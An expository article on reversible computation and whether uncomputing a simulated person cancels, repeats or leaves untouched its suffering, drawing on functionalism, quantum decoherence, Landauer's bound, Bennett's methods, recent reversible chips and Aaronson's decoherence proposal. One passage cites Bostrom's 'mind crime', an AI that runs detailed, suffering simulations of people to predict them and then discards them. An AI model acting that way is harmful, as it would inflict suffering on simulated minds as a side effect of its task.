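# Reversible computation and whether uncomputing a simulation undoes its suffering

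## The question and the ideas it rests on

A computational step is logically reversible if one can always recover the previous state from its result. A computer built from such steps can run a program forward and then backward until its memory is exactly as it was at the start, which computer scientists call uncomputing. For most programs this raises only engineering questions, but it raises philosophical ones if the program is a simulated person, meaning a program whose states correspond step by step to those of a human mind and which may or may not have experiences. If such a person suffers during the forward run, it is not obvious whether the backward run cancels the suffering, repeats it, or has no effect on it.

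In one example, a machine starts in a state S0, in which its memory holds the description of a person to whom nothing bad has happened yet. It then steps through states S1 to Sn, which together make up ten minutes in which the person is in severe pain. From Sn, the machine undoes its steps one by one, passing back through the same states until it reaches S0 again. It takes no input during the run and prints nothing. A second machine of the same make is also in S0 but has never run. No inspection of the two machines, however detailed, could show which one ran the simulation.

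Was there pain on the way forward, between S0 and Sn? Someone may answer no for a reason unrelated to the return, perhaps that programs never feel anything. Someone may also answer no because of the return, arguing that a run forward and back, taken as a whole, amounts to doing nothing. This second answer has the awkward consequence that whether the person is in pain nine minutes in would depend on something that has not happened yet, since the operator may not have decided by then whether to send the machine back.

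Uncomputing a simulation may itself produce experience, because the backward run visits every state that the forward run visited. If passing through those states was enough for pain the first time, whether the backward run is also painful depends on whether the order of the states matters. If it doesn't, uncomputing ten minutes of suffering adds another ten minutes of it.

If there was pain, does the return to S0 cancel it? An ordinary injury leaves a scar, a memory or a witness, but the person at S0 remembers nothing, because for her nothing has happened. One might conclude that a pain without after-effects is less bad than other pains. A much bolder conclusion is that it is no longer true that the pain took place. A person can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

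In *Reversible Computation and Experience*, a May 2001 post to the futurist Extropians mailing list, Lee Corbin asked whether a conscious machine of this kind is also conscious when it runs backward, and argued that it is. In *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, the physicists Davenport and Olum (2010) asked which systems count as observers in cosmology, and imagined a computer that simulates a brain and then "unthinks" its thoughts. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk at a physics workshop, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether a simulated brain run forward and back would have its experiences once, twice or not at all.

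### Why a simulation might suffer

Functionalism is the view that having experiences depends on how a process is organised, not on the material that carries it out. It supports the step from "the machine simulates pain" to "someone is in pain". To many people that step looks like a plain mistake, because a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example. Suppose pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. In humans, a particular kind of nerve activity may play this role. If something made of silicon plays the same role in another creature, that creature can be in pain too.

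An early version of functionalism closely fits the ten-minute case. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed treating a mind as a machine table, a list of rules that specify the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Most functionalists have since given up the table because each of its states is a state of the whole system. They now define a pain or a belief by its place in a web of causes and effects. A program that reproduced the whole web would still seem to reproduce the mental states in it.

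The argument that the simulation suffers needs the premises that pain consists in playing a certain role and that some state of the program plays that role. The second premise requires a functionalist to accept a simulated burn as a cause and a simulated wince as behaviour, because both are part of the simulation, just as the pain is. Corbin mentioned that a functionalist may also require the program to be in the right situation and to be able to respond to many possible inputs, not only the ones it gets. The machine in the example could meet this last condition on its forward run, since a different input would have sent it through different states.

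The main rivals hold that biology or physical structure matters. On the identity thesis, each type of mental state is a type of neural state, which seems to rule out pain in anything without a brain like ours, however well organised. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a related view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He disputes that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, the forward simulation involved no pain, and the other two questions do not arise. The philosopher Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Some machines might therefore have those properties, but it is a separate question whether a computer stepping from S0 to Sn would.

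Aaronson also looks to physical structure, but not to biology. He suggests that a conscious system must, as part of its own operation, irreversibly spread information into its surroundings. He finds it unsatisfying to credit brains with special "biological causal powers" without explaining them further, as he takes the philosopher John Searle to do.

Functionalism has strange consequences of its own, which are part of why people turn to such alternatives. Suppose that each person on Earth acts as one neuron by passing slips of paper to the others, and that they take several years to complete a single second of thought. If only organisation matters, passing these slips would create a mind. Some people think this refutes functionalism, while others accept the conclusion. The ten-minute case doesn't settle whether functionalism is true, so most of what one can say about the case is conditional.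 If functionalism or something close to it is true, then the three questions are real ones.

The condition worries people who expect there to be very many simulated minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for harm inside a computer's processes. For instance, an AI system might predict human behaviour by running simulations of people so detailed that they suffer, and then discard them. Software is easy to copy exactly, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that once a few digital minds are affordable, their number could soon grow exponentially until other constraints limit it.

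### What it takes to leave no trace

In the example, nothing *in the machine* differs at the end, but plenty may differ elsewhere. The fan has warmed the room, the electricity meter has moved, and the operator remembers pressing the button. Each of these is a trace, meaning a physical difference, however small or dispersed, that exists because a process took place. A single experiment provides the little quantum physics needed to see how hard it would be to leave no trace at all.

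When atoms are sent one at a time through a wall with two narrow slits, each lands at a single spot on a detector behind the wall. As more atoms land, the spots build up into a wave-like pattern, with bands where many land and gaps where few do. *Measurement-induced decoherence and information in double-slit interference* (Kincaid, McLelland and Zwolak, 2016) describes this build-up for particles in general. The patterns from the left slit alone and the right slit alone do not add up to these bands, so physicists describe the atom by a state that combines both alternatives, "left" and "right", called a superposition. The bands are interference, the measurable effect that shows that several alternatives were combined in one quantum state.

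Now let light shine on the region just beyond the slits, so that each atom scatters one photon, a particle of light, on its way through. Nobody catches the photon. If the wavelength is short compared with the distance between the slits, the bands disappear all the same. The physicist Brian Odom (2025), in *Beyond Copenhagen*, works through the reason. Write γL for the state of a photon that scattered at the left slit and γR for one that scattered at the right. Atom and photon now share a single state, which combines "atom left, photon γL" with "atom right, photon γR", and the chance of finding the atom at a point x is

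P(x) = ½|ψL(x)|² + ½|ψR(x)|² + Re[ψR*(x) ψL(x) ⟨γR|γL⟩]

Here ψL and ψR are the waves that reach x from the two slits. The first two terms are the single-slit patterns. The last term produces the bands and contains the factor ⟨γR|γL⟩, which measures how alike the two photon states are. With long-wavelength light, the photon leaves either slit in nearly the same state, so the factor is close to 1 and the bands survive even though a photon scattered. With short-wavelength light, the two states are entirely distinct, so the factor is 0 and the bands disappear.

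No observer is needed for the bands to weaken. According to the physicist Maximilian Schlosshauer in *Quantum Decoherence* (2019), it is enough that something in the world would reveal the atom's path if someone measured it. This is decoherence, the spread of information about a quantum system into its surroundings, after which the system's alternatives no longer show interference.

In *From Single to Multiple-Photon Decoherence in an Atom Interferometer*, Kokorowski, Cronin and colleagues at MIT observed decoherence in sodium atoms. They sent the atoms through gratings that gave each atom two paths, up to 20 micrometres apart, and crossed the paths with a laser. When the paths were much further apart than the light's wavelength of 590 nanometres, one scattered photon was enough to destroy the interference completely. The faint interference bands that remained at low laser power came from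 atoms that had scattered no photons.

The information can in principle be recovered. If one measures the direction in which each photon scattered and sorts the atoms accordingly, each batch shows clear bands again. The bands sit in a different place in each batch, so they blur together when the atoms are not sorted. *Atom Interferometers* (2007) describes a 1995 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues regained lost contrast this way, by counting only atoms whose photons had scattered into a narrow range of directions. Recovery quickly gets harder as each atom scatters more photons. If each atom scatters two photons and one is lost, the remaining photon is not enough to bring the bands back, although, as Odom points out, it is still enough to tell which slit the atom used.

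That asymmetry separates a trace from a record, which is a trace that is stable and can be copied. A single photon leaving the laboratory is a trace of the atom's path but a poor record of it, since there is only one and it will not come back. When many photons have scattered, each carries the same information, so one can catch a few, read off the path and leave the rest as they were. People ordinarily see objects this way. The surroundings of any large object fill up with records almost at once, and Schlosshauer calls the process usually irreversible "for all practical purposes", which is weaker than irreversible in principle.

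A trace doesn't have to carry off much energy either, so a computer could run almost without heat and still leave many traces. Schlosshauer repeats a rough estimate by the physicist Wojciech Zurek that a one-gram object at room temperature, in a superposition of two positions a centimetre apart, decoheres some 10⁴⁰ times faster than it loses energy to its surroundings.

The ten-minute case therefore comes in two versions. In one, a machine on a desk returns to S0, but the room keeps traces of the run. In the other, the run leaves no trace, not even a stray photon, and Davenport and Olum described an arrangement that would test for this. They put the computer behind one of two slits. An electron that takes the upper slit starts the simulation, which runs forward and then back and releases the electron in its original state. An electron that takes the lower slit is only delayed, so that the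 arrival times match. In between, the computer is in a superposition of having run and not having run. If interference bands appear on the screen at full strength, the run has left no trace anywhere. The experimenter will remember setting up the apparatus, but her memory is the same whichever slit the electron took.

Nobody has uncomputed a simulation of anything resembling a mind. Davenport and Olum say that asking whether the computation took place would be like asking which path an electron took, which is not normally a meaningful question. But they do not think they can dismiss the question when the computation simulates someone's thoughts.

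## Uncomputing, deleting and restoring from a backup

The machine in the ten-minute example can return from Sn to S0 only if every step between them is logically reversible. Ordinary processors rely on irreversible steps, so an operator who wants to uncompute a simulation has to build it from reversible ones.

### Steps that lose information

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Reversible Agents* (Hanson, 1992) puts the loss at one bit, since two bits go in and one comes out. Addition also loses information (a sum of 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2), and so does overwriting a memory cell.

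The controlled-NOT gate also takes two bits, but it outputs two. It leaves the first bit alone and flips the second if the first is 1.

| Input | AND | Controlled-NOT |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 |
| 01 | 0 | 01 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 |

Each input to the controlled-NOT gate gives a different output, so the output always identifies the input, and applying the gate a second time restores the original pair. The Toffoli gate works on three bits and flips the third if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which remain as a record of the inputs. As *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) notes, Toffoli gates are enough to compute any function. If an ordinary computer can simulate a person, a reversible one can too. The drawback is that leftover bits accumulate, because each AND keeps its inputs and a long program contains a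 great many ANDs.

### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it throws such bits away. Hanson explains the result by counting states. The known laws of physics are very nearly one-to-one, meaning that two different states of the universe do not turn into the same later state. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 before the machine sets it to 0 goes from two possible states to one. Something else must then go from fewer possible states to more, and in practice the surroundings do so by taking up heat. The minimum for each erased bit, known as Landauer's bound, is

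E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing 10¹⁵ bits would have to release only about three millionths of a joule.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasure. A logically reversible step can still give off heat, because a current warms the wire it runs through whatever the logic. The bound also does not make erasure thermodynamically irreversible, which would require an increase in the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings (roughly, how many microscopic arrangements they might be in). *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* compares the erasure of random data to the slow compression of a gas, in which entropy moves into the environment but none need be created. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*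 (2013) agrees that an infinitely slow erasure gives off exactly kT ln 2 of heat and adds nothing to the total entropy. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* argues that popular versions of Landauer's result overgeneralise it, and that neither logical nor thermodynamic reversibility implies the other.

Running an ideal erasure in reverse would draw the heat back in and fill the memory with random bits, so it would not recover the deleted state.

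Data that follow a pattern take less energy to erase. The first million digits of π look random, but a short program can produce them from a nearly empty memory, and a reversible version of it can turn them back into a nearly empty memory. According to *Second Thoughts on the Second Law*, erasing data generally takes only as much energy as erasing their compressed version. The simulated person's history is data of this kind. It may fill an enormous memory, but S0 and the program together determine every bit of it.

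### Compute, copy, uncompute

Landauer considered a machine that saves everything it would otherwise throw away. The records would soon fill its memory, and erasing them later would only postpone the heat. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, a report from May 2025, describes him moving on, convinced that reversible computing was a dead end. A younger colleague at IBM, Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, then showed how the machine could clear the records without erasing anything. For an input x and a function f, the memory goes through these stages:

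| Stage | Input | Working data | Result | Separate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | x | working data | f(x) | 0 |
| Copy | x | working data | f(x) | f(x) |
| Uncompute | x | 0 | 0 | f(x) |

In the compute stage, the machine logs each instruction it carries out, so that the log always determines the previous state. In the uncompute stage, it applies the inverse of each step in reverse order, which clears the log entry by entry. This also resets the output to 0, so the machine copies the output before uncomputing. Copying loses no information as long as the destination is blank. A controlled-NOT whose second bit is 0 turns (a, 0) into (a, a), and a second controlled-NOT removes the copy. The procedure takes about twice as many steps as the original program. Bennett also gave a longer version, for problems where the input can be calculated from the output,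 that removes the input and leaves only the output.

If the program is the simulated person, x is S0 and the working data are everything that happens to her on the way to Sn. The answer f(x) might be a single bit from which an experimenter learns whether she would have agreed to a medical procedure. When the machine finishes, it holds S0 and that bit.

The saving has no obvious upper limit. In *Negentropy Overrated?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagines a civilisation of a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) that runs for a googol googol years and writes a one-terabyte document. Running the civilisation reversibly and keeping the document would produce a terabyte of entropy, while a naive irreversible run would produce more than a googol googol googol bits.

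### Why quantum algorithms have to clean up

An ordinary computer can skip the uncomputing if its owner accepts the extra memory use or heat, but a quantum algorithm often cannot skip it. A quantum algorithm typically starts with a superposition of many inputs x, computes f for all of them together, and relies on interference between them to make a useful answer likely. In the two-slit experiment, the atom's paths interfere only to the extent that the scattered photon does not distinguish them. Leftover working data that differ from one input to another distinguish the inputs in the same way, which reduces the interference.

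If g(x) is the working data left over for input x, any interference between two inputs x and x′ is multiplied by ⟨g(x)|g(x′)⟩, which is 0 if their working data differ. This happens even if the data never leave the machine. After uncomputing, the working register holds 0 for every input, so the factor is 1 and the interference returns.

A single quantum bit is enough to show the effect. A Hadamard gate, one of the basic operations of a quantum computer, turns a 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. A second Hadamard gate turns the superposition back into 0, because the two contributions to the outcome 1 cancel. If a controlled-NOT copies the bit onto a blank one between the two Hadamard gates, measuring the original bit at the end gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, even if nobody looks at the copy. But if another controlled-NOT clears the copy before the second Hadamard gate, the outcome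 is always 0 again.

Many algorithms also clear f(x) after using it, for example, to change the sign of the alternatives for which f(x) is 1. Only reading the machine has no inverse. *Reversible simulation of irreversible computation* (Li, Tromp and Vitanyi, 1998) describes quantum computers as reversible except for the observation phases. Davenport and Olum's electron test also requires clearing the simulated brain's working data, because any leftover data would distinguish the electron's two paths.

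### Eight minutes with little memory

Bennett's 1973 procedure has to store the log of the entire run at once. In 1989 he published a method that uses much less memory but takes more time. It divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the simulated state, at the end of a segment. The machine needs the previous checkpoint both to create a checkpoint and to clear it. It clears a checkpoint by computing the same state again from the previous one and cancelling the two copies.

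An operator simulates eight minutes in one-minute segments and wants to end up with only S0 and the state after eight minutes. "Doing" a minute creates the checkpoint at its end, and "undoing" it clears that checkpoint. The straightforward way is to do all eight minutes and then undo the seventh, the sixth and so on back to the first. That takes 15 segment runs, and memory holds at most eight checkpoints besides S0.

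Bennett's method nests a pattern of "do, do, undo". To simulate two minutes, the machine does minute one, does minute two and then undoes minute one. To simulate four minutes, it does the first pair of minutes, does the second pair and then undoes the first, handling each pair in the same way as before. To simulate eight minutes, it does the same with blocks of four.

| Minutes covered | Forward runs | Backward runs | Total |
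|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 14 | 13 | 27 |

Undoing a block reverses the direction of every run in it, so the 4 backward runs in a four-minute block become forward runs. Adding these to the 5 forward runs from each of the two four-minute blocks gives 14 forward runs.

The extra runs keep the memory from ever holding more than four checkpoints besides S0. Li and colleagues treat the method as a game in which a player moves pebbles along a line, with each pebble representing a checkpoint. They prove that n pebbles can get no further than position 2ⁿ − 1 under the game's rules, so three checkpoints would reach only the seventh minute. The number of runs grows faster than the length of the simulation. A 1,024-minute simulation (about 17 hours) needs only 11 checkpoints, but it takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 one-minute segment runs, which add up to 41 days.

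In the eight-minute case, the machine runs the first minute eight times, four in each direction, and the last minute only once. If the person's pain falls in the first minute, a programmer who only wanted to save memory would have put her through eight runs of it. Individual steps are repeated even more often, because the machine keeps a short log during each of the 27 segment runs and has to clear it. To do a minute, the machine runs it forward, saves the checkpoint and retraces the minute. Undoing a minute also takes one pass in each direction. If the operator wants to keep only a short answer and not the state after eight minutes, the machine must copy out the answer and reverse the entire procedure, which brings the total to 54 segment runs.

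All this repetition comes from converting a program whose steps lose information. A programmer could avoid it by writing the simulation in logically reversible steps from the start. Adding b × c to a is such a step, because subtracting b × c undoes it. A game-engine programmer who took part in *Negentropy Overrated?* thought he could easily write a basic neural network simulator this way, using about four times the memory. The machine that steps from S0 to Sn and straight back also works this way.

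Engineers might also compromise by erasing a little data. Li and colleagues show that a few irreversible erasures reduce the memory needed, provided they happen at precise moments during the run and not all at the end. An efficient simulation of a person might therefore combine forward runs, backward runs and deletions in a mixture that nobody chose for her sake.

### Four ways to end a simulation

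The ways of disposing of a finished simulation differ in what they leave behind, whether or not they differ morally. The table assumes that someone may have copied an answer to a separate device before disposal.

| Act | In the machine | In the surroundings | In the copied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Blank memory or unrelated data | Heat and radiation from the run, plus at least Landauer's bound for each bit of incompressible data | The answer remains |
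| Restore from a backup | S0, and usually the backup file | Heat and radiation from the run, plus heat from overwriting the final state | The answer remains |
| Uncompute on a classical machine | S0 | Heat and radiation from both the forward and the backward run | The answer remains |
| Uncompute on an isolated quantum computer | S0 | Nothing that depends on the states inside, if the isolation is perfect | The answer remains, and is a trace |

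Someone who can examine only the working memory can't tell restoring from uncomputing, because both end in S0. Restoring overwrites the final state and releases its information into the room as heat, while uncomputing turns the final state back into S0 one step at a time.

Uncomputing on a classical machine still leaves many traces. Every bit in a chip is a voltage that many electrons maintain, and they constantly disturb the material around them. The backward run does not recover what the forward run emitted. A photon that left the casing in minute three keeps traveling while the machine retraces that minute and emits more photons. Better energy recovery would not solve this, because even a little energy can leave a trace.

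Only the isolated quantum computer comes close to leaving no trace, and even that depends on what counts as part of the machine. In a typical design, the electronics that drive the computation sit outside the isolated part and warm the room. They leave evidence that someone ran the program, but no record of the states inside. Davenport and Olum's arrangement avoids this because the outside equipment does the same thing whether or not the simulation runs.

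Errors are another obstacle to reversing a computation. In *Negentropy Overrated?* a sceptic objects that cosmic rays and thermal noise will cause errors in any real computer, that correcting them produces heat, and that a machine needs a very low error rate to reverse its computation. The reply is that the heat depends on the error rate of the components, which known physics allows engineers to reduce almost to zero in the long run. Neither side gives a figure for a simulation as large as a mind.

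Copying an answer before uncomputing can undo much of what isolation achieves. Suppose the simulated brain in the electron experiment produces the answer 1, and the computer copies it onto a blank bit before uncomputing. That bit is now 1 if the electron took the upper slit and 0 if it took the lower one, so the bands disappear. If the answer were 0, the copy would be identical to a blank bit and the bands would remain. The machine could still clear the copy by computing the answer again and applying another controlled-NOT. Once someone has read the answer, it is also in her eyes, her brain and the light in the room, which the machine's gates can't act on.

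### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Landauer's bound accounts for little of the heat from today's chips. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the switching energy of CMOS, the standard chip technology, at about a million times the bound. When a wire in a CMOS chip goes from 0 to 1, charge flows in at the full supply voltage and loses energy as heat. When the wire goes back to 0, the stored charge drains to ground. An adiabatic chip instead raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so most of the charge flows back into the power supply.

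Uncomputing has a practical use here. Thornton points out that the charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit uncomputes its state. A gate that erases a bit in such a chip therefore loses the full switching energy, not just Landauer's minimum. He gives the energy lost per cycle approximately as

E(t) ≈ (RC/t) CV² + E₀ + Pt

where t is the time taken to ramp the voltage V, and R and C are the resistance and capacitance of the circuit. E₀ is a fixed residue from imperfect transistors, and P is the power that leaks away continuously. Running more slowly reduces the first term but increases the last, so a real circuit has a best speed and can't approach zero loss just by slowing down.

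In principle, reversible gates such as the Toffoli gate have no fundamental lower bound on the heat they give off, according to DeBenedictis (2026) in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. Quanta Magazine reports that Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, calculated in 2022 that a reversible computer must still emit some heat, but emits less the more slowly it runs. The two results are compatible because an ideal gate can get as close to zero heat as one likes, but only by running more and more slowly.

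Progress towards a usable chip has been slow. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none reached the complexity that a commercial product needs. He mainly blames the inductors that store the returning charge, because they waste too much of its energy, and he proposes superconducting ones instead. He estimates that a cooled controller chip for a quantum computer would need one layer of superconducting material and a high-end AI processor would need hundreds.

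The London start-up Vaire, which Earley co-founded, has gone furthest in public. Before its first chip arrived, the company expected, based on simulations, to recycle 50% of the energy. Clarke, in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, reported that the chip's logic was limited to simple circuits such as adders because the engineers had concentrated on the power supply. In May 2025 Vaire said that early tests of its components pointed to a similar saving, but Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified this. That August, the complete test chip, Ice River, used only about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) still described the component that September as promising and said that further demonstrators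 must follow. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

If a regular chip uses a million times Landauer's bound on each switch, a saving of 30% leaves it at about 700,000 times. Individual devices come much closer to the bound. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy, though it works at −269°C and the figure excludes the energy for refrigeration. Forecasts in this field deserve some caution. In 1992, Hanson extrapolated a trend of several decades and expected the average loss per logic operation to fall below one bit by 2015. The designers of these chips are trying to save energy rather than hide what the chip has done, and their work doesn't require the isolation that a run without traces would need.

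### What an agent cannot take back

The person in the ten-minute example gets no input from outside. Hanson asked what would change for a robot that runs on reversible hardware but also has to look around, act and talk. One of his robots searches a maze for food. It can remember every wall it touches, eat, and then retrace its path, undoing each measurement on the way. Back at the start, it knows that it has eaten but not where. To remember where the food was, it has to use some blank memory, and erasing that record later would release at least the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle. A similar requirement applies to a robot that leaves the maze and stays out, because its final position depends on what it learned about the walls.

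If a wall moves after the robot has measured it, the robot can no longer undo the measurement by touching the wall again, and must store or erase the outdated bit. It can limit how many such bits it accumulates by summarising quickly. For example, when it reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out and keep only a tag that marks the entrance. Hanson suspects that outdated bits would make up most of what any agent with an ordinary interest in its surroundings must store or erase. Even an agent that ignores the world must occasionally erase something if it runs indefinitely in a finite memory, because the memory needed for Bennett's checkpoints grows with the length of the run.

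Conversation can use little energy by comparison if both sides cooperate. A receiver can "unsend" a message to a sender who still remembers it, and the two copies cancel. If the sender has forgotten it, the receiver has to use energy to erase it. Suppose the simulated person had spent her ten minutes talking to the operator. To return the machine to S0 and leave no trace of the conversation, the operator would have to take back everything he had said to her and return everything she had said to him, including his memory of it.

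## Aaronson's proposal that experience requires irreversible decoherence

Aaronson describes the ten-minute case in the notation of quantum computing. An operator simulates a brain by applying a transformation U, then clears the working data by applying the inverse, U⁻¹. Aaronson asks whether the brain has its experiences once, twice or not at all, and tentatively answers "not at all". He suspects that a process an operator can reverse so completely was never conscious, even halfway through.

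### The condition

Aaronson proposes that a conscious system must produce irreversible decoherence as an intrinsic part of its operation. It must keep taking microscopic fluctuations and "irreversibly amplifying them into stable, copyable, macroscopic classical records". Suppose that the chance movements of a few ions determine whether a neuron in someone's brain fires, and that this determines whether she says yes or no. Her voice shakes the air, listeners remember the word, and light reflected from her lips leaves through the window. The tiny difference in how the ions moved is now recorded in many places, and nobody can gather all the copies back in. Aaronson uses cosmology to answer whether doing so is impossible in principle or only in practice.

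Aaronson proposes irreversible decoherence as a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one, so it could rule out suffering in a simulated person but couldn't establish it. Quantum bits can decohere too, and nobody thinks this makes them conscious. A conscious system would also have to carry out complex computations or meet other requirements that Aaronson doesn't claim to know. He told one commenter that even decoherence and the ability to pass for a human in conversation might not be enough together. The amount of decoherence matters too. He thinks a single photon escaping from an otherwise isolated quantum computer would make no difference, because it would carry away only a few quantum bits of information.

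Aaronson's proposal differs from other ideas about quantum mechanics and the mind. He sees no evidence that the brain processes information non-classically, whereas the physicist Roger Penrose holds that microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, make the brain sensitive to uncomputable effects of quantum gravity. Aaronson claims only that consciousness requires decoherence. He doesn't think that minds cause it, since trillions of decoherence events take place every second in stars and on uninhabited planets. He wants a defensible line between the systems that people want to regard as conscious and the systems they don't, a task he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem", and he doesn't try to explain why anything is conscious.

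Aaronson published the talk with a note that it was for entertainment only, and said he was defending the view more from a sense of intellectual obligation than because he was convinced of it. Several people who heard the talk told him they could accept a relative version, on which there are no absolute facts about what is conscious, only facts about who should regard whom as conscious. He was happy with that version too. Oddly, it implies that if an operator can copy and rewind a simulation of two people talking, the operator should regard neither person as conscious, but the two should regard each other as conscious.

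### The clean digital abstraction layer

If irreversible amplification were enough, a Geiger counter would meet the condition, because it turns the decay of a single atomic nucleus into a click that everyone in the room can hear and remember. Aaronson excludes the counter because it has a clean digital abstraction layer. A system has such a layer if an outside observer could, without destroying the system, produce a large-scale description that predicts its behaviour very accurately, given knowledge of its surroundings. Quantum uncertainty may appear in this description only as random noise with known statistics.

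Two Geiger counters next to identical sources click at different moments, but the statistics of the clicks are the same, and physicists can calculate them. One can therefore treat the decays as part of the environment that the counter detects rather than as part of the counter. The counter itself is then a simple device that anyone can copy well enough.

Aaronson considers it an open question whether a brain has a clean layer. A list of the neurons and the strengths of their connections might be enough to predict what a person will do, apart from small differences due to chance. But the prediction might also require details of the neurons' internal states, or of the configuration of their sodium-ion channels, that nobody could obtain without wrecking the brain. Neuroscientists often model these influences as random noise, but Aaronson points out that nobody fully understands them yet and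 that they have no obvious counterpart in a transistor.

If the necessary detail goes down to the quantum level, the obstacle to copying is a law of physics and not a lack of skill. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state. The controlled-NOT gate, which can copy a 0 or a 1 onto a blank bit, illustrates the problem. If the first bit is an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the gate acts on both alternatives and produces

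(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

but two separate copies of the superposition would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2

Any other device that copies 0 and 1 correctly fails in the same way, because a quantum operation acts on each alternative and adds up the results. Measuring the bit first doesn't help, since the measurement gives only a 0 or a 1 and destroys the superposition.

If a person's choices depended on unknown states of this kind, nobody could clone her, and an outsider might not be able to calculate the odds of what she will do next. Aaronson calls this Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that people can't express as an agreed probability. Radioactive decay is different, because physicists can calculate the probability that an atom will decay within the next hour.

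The proposal therefore has two parts, and a system has to satisfy both of them to be a candidate for consciousness.

| System | Irreversible decoherence? | Clean digital abstraction layer? | Could it be conscious on this proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Yes | Unknown | Yes, if it has no such layer |
| Geiger counter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary digital computer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Isolated quantum computer | No | Depends on whether anyone can know its starting state | No |

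The proposal needs the decoherence requirement to rule out consciousness in an isolated quantum computer. If the computer starts in a state that nobody knows, nobody can copy it, so a rule that copyable systems aren't conscious would not exclude it. But a quantum computer works only as long as it doesn't decohere. To simulate a brain and reverse the simulation perfectly, engineers would have to use error correction to protect the computer from decoherence. On Aaronson's assumption, the simulation would then not be conscious.

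An ordinary chip constantly decoheres and gives off heat, but it also has a clean layer, the voltages in its transistors, which the microscopic events behind the heat don't affect. An observer could read those voltages without damaging the chip and build a second machine that responds to everything in the same way. In his replies to commenters, Aaronson says that a classical process which outsiders can copy and predict this well would not be conscious. He is less definite in the talk itself, where he says that a conscious system "might well be unclonable", which leaves open whether consciousness requires unclonability or the two would just be expected to occur together. Going by the talk's main statement alone, someone could argue that a laptop meets the condition because it can't run without giving off heat.

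If the replies give Aaronson's considered view, the person in the ten-minute example feels nothing on any machine that can return to S0. She is not conscious on a desktop computer because someone could copy her, or on an isolated quantum computer because nothing decoheres. Running the simulation backward removes no pain in either case, because the forward run produced none.

The proposal allows for artificial minds. Aaronson imagines computers with components that respond to microscopic accidents much as neurons do, so that nobody could build even a decent probabilistic model of one without taking it apart. Such a computer might be conscious. But nobody could manufacture two identical ones, and nobody could uncompute what had happened in one, because that would require controlling all the accidents.

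Neuroscience could refute the proposal. If scientists scanned a woman's brain without harming her, and the copy behaved exactly as she does, she would have a clean layer, but hardly anyone would conclude that she had never been conscious. In one reply, Aaronson says that such a discovery would vindicate the view that minds are computations and show his own view to be wrong. In others, he says that if aliens could copy, predict and rewind humans, humans ought to regard themselves as automata, and he accepts that an ethical system should then have no concern for him. Giving up the proposal seems more reasonable, because a person in pain has better evidence of her pain than anyone has for the proposal.

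### An argument from puzzles

Aaronson finds no independent argument for the condition convincing. He mentions that a sense of passing time is central to experience and that the passage of time is connected to the second law of thermodynamics, but he doesn't rely on this. His case for the condition is that many puzzles would go away if it were true.

One puzzle concerns a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote on the results, in case a component fails. If running the program is enough to produce a mind, it is unclear whether this produces one mind or three, and whether it matters if the runs happen on different planets or in different centuries. Aaronson answers that there could be three minds if, and only if, the runs were tied to different sets of decoherence events. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his view. Three ordinary chips each give off their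 own heat, which suggests three minds, but each also has a clean layer, which means there are none. On hardware without a clean layer there could be three minds, but nothing would guarantee that the three runs agree, so a majority vote would no longer be a simple check for errors.

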